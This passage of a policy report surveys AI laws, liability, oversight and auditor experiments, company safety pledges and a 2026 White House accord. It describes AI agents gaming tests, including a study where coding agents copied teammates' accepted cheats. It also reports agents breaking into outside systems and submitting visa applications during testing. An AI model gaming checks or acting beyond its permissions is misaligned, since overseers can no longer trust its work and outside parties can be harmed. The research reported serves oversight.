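| **Who** | Sellers and users | Suppliers and users of listed systems | Developers above 10^25 operations, or whose model the Commission adds | Developers above 10^26, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 |
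| **What: disclose** | Nothing | Technical records, instructions, serious incidents | Documents, risk reports, serious incidents | Framework, model reports, internal risks, incidents | Results of risk work |
| **What: be safe** | Avoid the banned use | Reduce risks, allow human control, be accurate and secure | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, prevent theft | Follow the company's own framework | Assess and reduce risks |
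| **Test** | No figures | Technical standards, not yet complete | The developer's own criteria, which the AI Office can challenge | The company's own framework | Ministry guidance |
| **Checker** | National authorities | Usually the supplier, then national authorities | AI Office | Attorney general, using reports sent to state offices | Science ministry |
| **Consequence** | Up to 7% of turnover or €35 million | Up to 3% or €15 million, removal from the market | Up to 3% or €15 million, restriction or recall | Up to $1 million; in New York $3 million for repeats | Up to 30 million won |

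The weakest part of all these laws is the test for whether a developer has complied. None sets a test as definite as the freeze law's 1,000 trials without a violation, so a regulator who accuses a developer of taking too little care will have to argue about how much care was enough. Disclosure duties are easier to enforce because anyone can see that a company has not published its framework, but they prevent harm only if somebody acts on what the framework contains.

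The EU's law is the strongest as written, since its regulator can examine a model and remove it from the market. The only safety measures that California and New York require are those a company has put in its own framework. These state laws are still stronger than ordinary pledges, because a company that breaks its promises can face financial penalties as well as embarrassment.

### What falls outside

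The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea makes a similar exception. The California and New York laws exclude lawful federal government activity from "catastrophic risk", and California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A weapon that selects its own targets is therefore outside all these laws if a government uses it lawfully.

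The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, unless the testing happens in "real world conditions". It is debatable whether a test counts as real-world if the developer meant to keep an agent in a simulation but the agent reached the internet. California's law goes further because it applies as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model, and it covers internal use. But it mainly requires summaries of the risk. New York fully exempts academic research by its universities.

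The original developer of a model that anyone can download has duties when it publishes the model, but a recall order can't delete copies on private computers. Someone who removes the safeguards usually doesn't take on the developer's duties, because under the Commission's guidance a person who modifies a model normally counts as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, that is 6 × 10^24, and removing its refusals would take a tiny fraction of that. A person who then makes abusive images still breaks the European ban on use, as well as criminal law, but enforcement depends on the police finding them.

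A law can apply beyond the borders of the place that passed it, but distance can weaken its effect. Cooley notes that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state. A company with customers and bank accounts in the EU or New York has much more reason to comply than a criminal group running a downloaded model from a country that won't extradite its members.

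A developer can avoid many duties if its model is below the size thresholds, even if the model is dangerous. For example, the developer of an 8-billion-parameter model that specialises in finding software flaws could avoid all of California's duties, and also the EU's heavier ones unless the Commission added the model to the European list. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

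These laws are least suited to harm that builds up over many lawful uses. The American definition requires a single incident, so even $1.5 billion lost in 300,000 separate frauds of $5,000 each would not normally qualify. A hospital could use a compliant diagnostic system exactly as instructed while its doctors slowly lost the ability to spot tumours unaided. The most relevant duty is the AI Act's rule on "AI literacy", which the Omnibus weakened. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

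### Who pays when a system causes harm

People hurt by an AI system can't collect the fines in these laws, so they have to sue for compensation under liability law, which is much older than AI. A Californian bitten by a dog can usually claim damages from the owner, and one burned by a faulty kettle from the manufacturer. A person or company is liable in both cases, even though the dog is almost certainly conscious and the kettle almost certainly isn't.

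In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

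California has a similar rule in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts the law among more than a dozen on AI that the state enacted in 2025.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not make them automatically liable. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim still has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The defendant may still argue that somebody else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable can come close to the defense the statute forbids. For example, a developer who can't argue that the agent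 decided by itself to delete the records may argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected an agent to do so. That argument gets harder to make after each published incident, because a harm that has happened before is easier to foresee.

New York's RAISE Act has no such rule. It leaves developers free to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, and a developer could try to describe its model's autonomy as such a factor. A court might well reject that argument, as the Canadian tribunal did.

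The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume one, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

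The directive protects private individuals, and it covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. If an AI agent deleted a European business's database, the business would need another claim, most likely under its contract with the seller. The seller usually drafts that contract and can use it to limit its liability.

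## Experiments on codes, human oversight and auditors

Guidelines and laws about AI depend on people doing particular jobs well. A code of ethics prevents harm only if somebody decides differently because of it, and a right to human review does little good if the reviewer approves the machine's mistakes. Researchers have run experiments on how well people do some of these jobs, usually by changing something for a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with another. Few of the experiments involved AI companies, so how well the results apply to those companies depends on how similar the people and incentives were.

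### Does reading a code change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, offers its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code influences such decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. All participants then said what they would do in 11 situations, most based on dilemmas programmers had posted online.

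The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment had too few people to rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the professionals' answers on emissions runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tests what the code adds to a general appeal. Several earlier experiments in other occupations found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

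A questionnaire also measures only intentions. Some people who said they would refuse might give in when a real manager is waiting for the software. A code could give them a respectable reason to refuse, but the questionnaire could not measure this effect.

After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students who had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence programmers more than a code does. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more cautious anyway. Only one professional mentioned it, so the pattern could not be checked among professionals.

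### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Many laws, including the EU's AI Act, rely on a person to oversee an AI system. Green (2021), a public policy scholar, examined 41 policies that require such oversight of algorithms in government and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because somebody appears to be in charge, and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

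A later experiment supports the first criticism. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or an ordinary one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system's advice, and did so about 55% of the time. Their oversight did not prevent the ordinary system's discrimination.

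One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to hire one qualified applicant instead of another can look reasonable, so an overseer who judges one file at a time may see no sign of a bias that shows only across hundreds of recommendations. Making the system itself fairer worked somewhat better, reducing gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination.

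These professionals rejected about 45% of the advice, so they were not rubber-stamping it. But overseers who often overrule a system can still make decisions worse. Suppose a system advises a bank on 1,000 loans and is wrong about 100 of them. An overseer who overrules 45% of the advice at random corrects 45 errors but also reverses 405 correct recommendations, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 460. The test proposed earlier for insurers' doctors should therefore also include files in which the system was right.

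Doctors can also defer too much to AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans, with and without AI help. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This figure doesn't show whether they made more or fewer errors overall with AI than without it.

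In these experiments people judged one recommendation at a time, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds of steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this makes oversight much harder. When an agent keeps asking for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, people who hand work to agents lose the skills they need to check it. Developers may then use careless approvals as training data, which could reinforce the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed other research and ran no experiment of their own.

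*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in the first experiment, 12% in the second and 26% in the third. The lead agent also caught a value that the person had entered wrongly by a factor of ten. There was no comparison group, so these figures can't show whether a different kind of supervision would have caught more errors.

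Whether oversight that catches 12% of errors is better than none depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and its overseers catch 120 of these cases. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the overseers have helped 120 people. If it bought the system only because the promise of oversight made it look safe, the fair comparison is between the 880 people still wrongly refused each year and the number its staff would have wrongly refused without the system.

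Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. Asking for evidence in advance is sensible because untested oversight has worked poorly. Democratic approval would be harder to apply to a private bank or insurer, and organizations would need new evidence whenever a supplier replaced the underlying model, which now happens several times a year.

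Lack of time makes all of this worse. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's remark that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. None of these studies tested whether overseers do better with more time, or when somebody checks their work and pays them for accuracy. A large experiment tested that kind of change, but with auditors.

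### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Despite these apparently strict safeguards, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

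Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test another arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
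- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat visits earned more (52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. They found that the old audits were largely false. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

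Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining. But some false reporting continued, and suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

Factories with the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Most of the drop was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts.

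The way the regulator penalized factories probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits made a penalty more likely but no larger, so only factories that faced a severe penalty had much reason to respond.

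Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The auditors' pollution figures jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time. The researchers expect that some of the changes would fail alone. A higher fee without repeat visits, for example, would let an auditor keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the visiting engineers began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300.

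American law is building a system for AI that resembles the old one in Gujarat, since developers will choose their own auditors. Companies also promised to hire auditors in the White House accord. California's rules on auditors' finances remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor chosen by the developer still has a reason to be lenient, to be hired again. None of these rules includes random assignment or repeat checks by somebody else.

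### When AI agents see each other cheat

AI agents now do some of the work that rules are supposed to govern. They write code in teams, often with an automatic check that accepts or rejects what they submit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how rule-breaking spreads in such teams, each with its design and analysis fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a separate session of one of six commercial models.

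The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a set of tests that the code should pass. In nearly all the experiments, one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the expected wrong answer. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

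Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives its results in several situations.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, with a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and the teammate was penalised | 68% |
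| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer has judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| Record contains an unmarked cheat, and an honest teammate posts a warning in the chat | 20% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

Some of the rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw its verdicts cheated anyway. When the automatic check, rather than the reviewer, rejected a cheat, most agents copied it. A warning from an honest teammate worked fairly well before the check accepted the cheat, but much less well afterwards. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

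Agents sometimes cheated without having seen an example. In newly formed teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

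Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably partly right. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, which would explain why the same cheat spreads more with that label than without it. They may also learn the method from the record, which contains code that passes a test that can only be passed by cheating. That would explain why agents copy even rejected cheats. If permission is the main cause, a company can help by marking work as accepted only after it has passed further, hidden tests. If the method matters more, the company would have to remove the cheat from the record, which Vaid recommends testing.

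How far the cheating spreads depends on the set-up. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record). But there was little sign that the effect lasted. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

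Not every model copied the cheating. With an accepted cheat in the record, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. A study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may change with the task. Every experiment involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the results don't show how often such cheating begins in ordinary use.

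### From factories and questionnaires to AI companies

Of these experiments, only the Gujarat one followed a reform through to a reduction in harm, in real businesses that faced real penalties. It is good evidence that auditors report more honestly when the audited company neither chooses nor pays them and somebody rechecks their work. There is no comparable evidence that reading a code of ethics helps. Ordinary human review did badly in the largest experiment on it, though better-designed review might do better. Early warnings changed AI agents' behaviour a great deal, much more than rejecting a cheat did.

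The conflict of interest in Gujarat should carry over fairly well to AI, where it may be worse. A factory auditor who loses a client can look for another among hundreds, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. The remedy is harder to copy. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the result with a legal limit, but evaluators who disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon may have used different methods. A repeat check therefore needs a test that gives roughly the same answer each time. There are also few qualified auditors to assign at random.

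Penalties matter as much as auditors' honesty. Gujarat's regulator could shut factories down, and the factories most at risk of closure cut their pollution. Honest audits could matter a good deal in the EU, where the regulator can also order a product off the market. California's penalties are much smaller, so better information about a company that earns billions might change its behaviour only if customers, courts or the legislature acted on it.

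The developers whom McNamara and colleagues studied do much the same work as many people at AI companies, but each of them answered alone, and few programmers at a large company decide alone whether to release a model. The experiment also provides little evidence about a code that gives a safety team the power to delay a release, which is a different intervention from a code that people only read. The bankers and recruiters in the European study are closer to the people whom the AI Act expects to oversee high-risk systems. That study is a weaker guide to engineers who supervise coding agents, because they understand the technology better but have far more output to check.

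Employers could also try Gujarat's method on overseers by paying them for catching planted errors like those in the test for insurers' doctors. This might well reduce careless approvals, but a bonus would not help a recruiter see a bias that is invisible in any single file.

Of these experiments, Vaid's simulated teams most resemble work at AI companies, where agents already write much of the code. The results are also the most likely to go out of date, since a new model may behave quite differently. Publicity may affect agents and people differently. All the students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal, which cost the company about $30 billion, declined to imitate it, while 68% of agents copied a cheat after reading that its author had been penalized. The student result is only a correlation, but companies should not assume that agents will treat a record of past violations as a warning.

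Vaid's results also suggest that a regulator should not test agents only in isolation. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it ran alone, but in 94% once it saw a teammate succeed by cheating. An evaluation that ran the model alone would not have detected that increase. The freeze law's 1,000 trials would have the same limitation if each agent worked alone, so some of the trials should let the agent read that another agent changed a customer's records during a freeze and that the system accepted the change.

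## Whether companies keep voluntary safety promises

In Han and colleagues' simulations, safety promises worked because somebody punished the developers who broke them. Real pledges seldom carry a penalty. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody had the job of monitoring them.

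### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The questions included whether a company brought in outsiders to try to make its model misbehave and whether it had a programme for detecting disloyal staff. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

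The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the researchers' cut-off date. Scores on particular promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 of 16 |
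| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share such information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every kind of risk the commitment names | 2 of 16 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Companies scored lowest of the eight commitments on protecting model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them has the model. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) The next lowest score, 34%, was for the commitment to reward outsiders who find and report flaws.

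Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what they had made public, and the companies had promised to publish very little. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public document, which doesn't show that the company broke a promise. This matters most for security, where the 17% probably understates what companies do, because they have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. Companies don't have that excuse for rewards for reporting flaws, because people have to know about a reward before they will respond to it.

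Other scores are too generous. The commitment to label AI-made sound and images scored 92%, but half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So 53% is closer to the share of promises for which a diligent outsider could find some evidence than to the share that companies kept.

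The study also can't show that the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies scored high for things they were already doing before they signed. The researchers recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report after, say, six months on what they changed.

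### Later scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2023 pause letter, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very powerful systems. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

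The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions and the list of companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any given company became more secretive.

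Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52%.

These scorecards measure what companies write down and, to a lesser extent, what they do. They don't measure harm. A company could raise its grade just by writing better policies. The grades still help identify promises that are missing altogether, and a journalist or an investor can read them without knowing how to test a model.

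### From threshold to decision

A safety framework turns the if-then idea into company policy. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests its models for signs of that capability during development. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have the framework's safeguards in place, which may include filters on what the model will answer and stronger protection of its weights. Senior managers then decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and if not, the developer is supposed to hold the model back.

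At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this sort. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Its tests could not rule out that the model had passed the policy's threshold for help with weapons, so Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards, including filters for conversations about biological weapons. This is a fairly good example of a company keeping a burdensome promise. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the original standard in time.

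### Promises that companies loosened

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In the third version, in February 2026, it withdrew that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now says it will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised regular public reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals against which it would publicly grade its progress.

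Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The company added that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone.

The race models give some support to Anthropic's main reason. In Gan's illustration, restraint by one lab achieves only about 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would, though that is still worth having if the full reduction is large. The old promise was valuable mainly because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive, but Anthropic withdrew it because stopping had become too expensive. The new condition makes it much easier to avoid stopping, since a company that thinks it is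 second can carry on. Amodei's call in September 2026 for limits that bind every developer is at least consistent with the reason Anthropic gave in February.

OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Such a clause makes the competitive pressure explicit, but it also means that the least careful company can lead others to loosen their requirements.

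In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. By then the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. The company said it wanted to spread safety work across its research groups, but that doesn't explain why the team hadn't received the computing power.

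### The White House accord

The next pledge to the White House followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the pledge, which is about a page long, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term for AI that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt that day. But *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

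The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for it, and the heads of the other five signed for theirs. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this time. The accord commits each company to four "layers" of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use. These cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes.
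2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text says that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, but that the companies are committed to them anyway.

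At first the accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out. (Stan lists Musk's company as SpaceX.)

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
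| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Under the last item, companies need only aim to hold the meeting. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and does not require anyone to publish what they find.

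### What could make the companies comply

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as Basu reports, compared it to a constitution. But the news site Semafor described it as "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The administration deliberately avoided binding rules. When the White House released the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

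The government can still put pressure on the signatories. In October its task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Companies that depend on the government for contracts and permits have reason to take the warning seriously, but they can't know in advance how it will affect them.

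The law may also offer a way to enforce some of these promises. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as one of the task force's two leaders. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might be able to act against a company that told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none, but probably not against one whose auditor was merely undemanding, because the accord doesn't specify how demanding an auditor should be.

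That omission is the main complaint of Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses technology companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties and a second body to review their work. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the accord's text supports the complaint. The Gujarat trial of auditor independence also gives reason to worry about auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit.

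Even an excellent auditor could establish only a limited amount, because audits under the accord check whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company's control is a weekly review of every connection its agents make to outside computers, and an auditor confirms that staff carry it out. An agent could still break into a hospital's network the day after a review and have six days there before anyone looked, even though the control had operated as intended. The accord's promise that models will not hack other systems is much stronger, since one unintended break-in would breach it. But that promise has no test or penalty, and the company that a breach would embarrass is usually the first to know about it.

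### Is self-regulation enough?

Opinions of the accord differ roughly according to how much people expect from companies. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

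Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, made the opposite case at Brookings shortly before the companies signed. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he argues that the public needs some assurance that AI companies will make decisions in its interest. The accord doesn't provide this, because its auditors and board committees answer to the company, and a board's usual duty is to shareholders. Even a committee that is fully independent of the managers can approve a risk that falls mostly on outsiders.

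Speed is the best argument for Cato's position. If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing, while the compulsory audits in Illinois will not begin until January 2028. Because the technology changes every few months, a weak check now could prevent more harm than a stronger one in two years. The two are compatible, unless legislators decide that the weak check makes the stronger one unnecessary.

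The signatories' record gives some reason to expect partial compliance. All six except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, and those five averaged 71% in Wang and colleagues' study, compared with 53% for all companies.

### What happened in the chemical industry

AI pledges are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on harm. The chemical industry has a longer record with voluntary pledges. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared both public anger and new laws. Their trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to join and promise to follow detailed codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours. For its first decade or so the programme required no outside audit, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

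In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. American law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what the companies said about the programme. They weighted each release by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

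Pollution fell across the industry in those years, so the association could point to real progress by its members. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme was probably not responsible. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its requirements.

Members and non-members may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, so this doesn't prove that the programme made matters worse. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for such differences and reached a similar result, finding that plants whose owners took part released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But in a companion study, the same researchers found that the programme cut accidents by about two-thirds.

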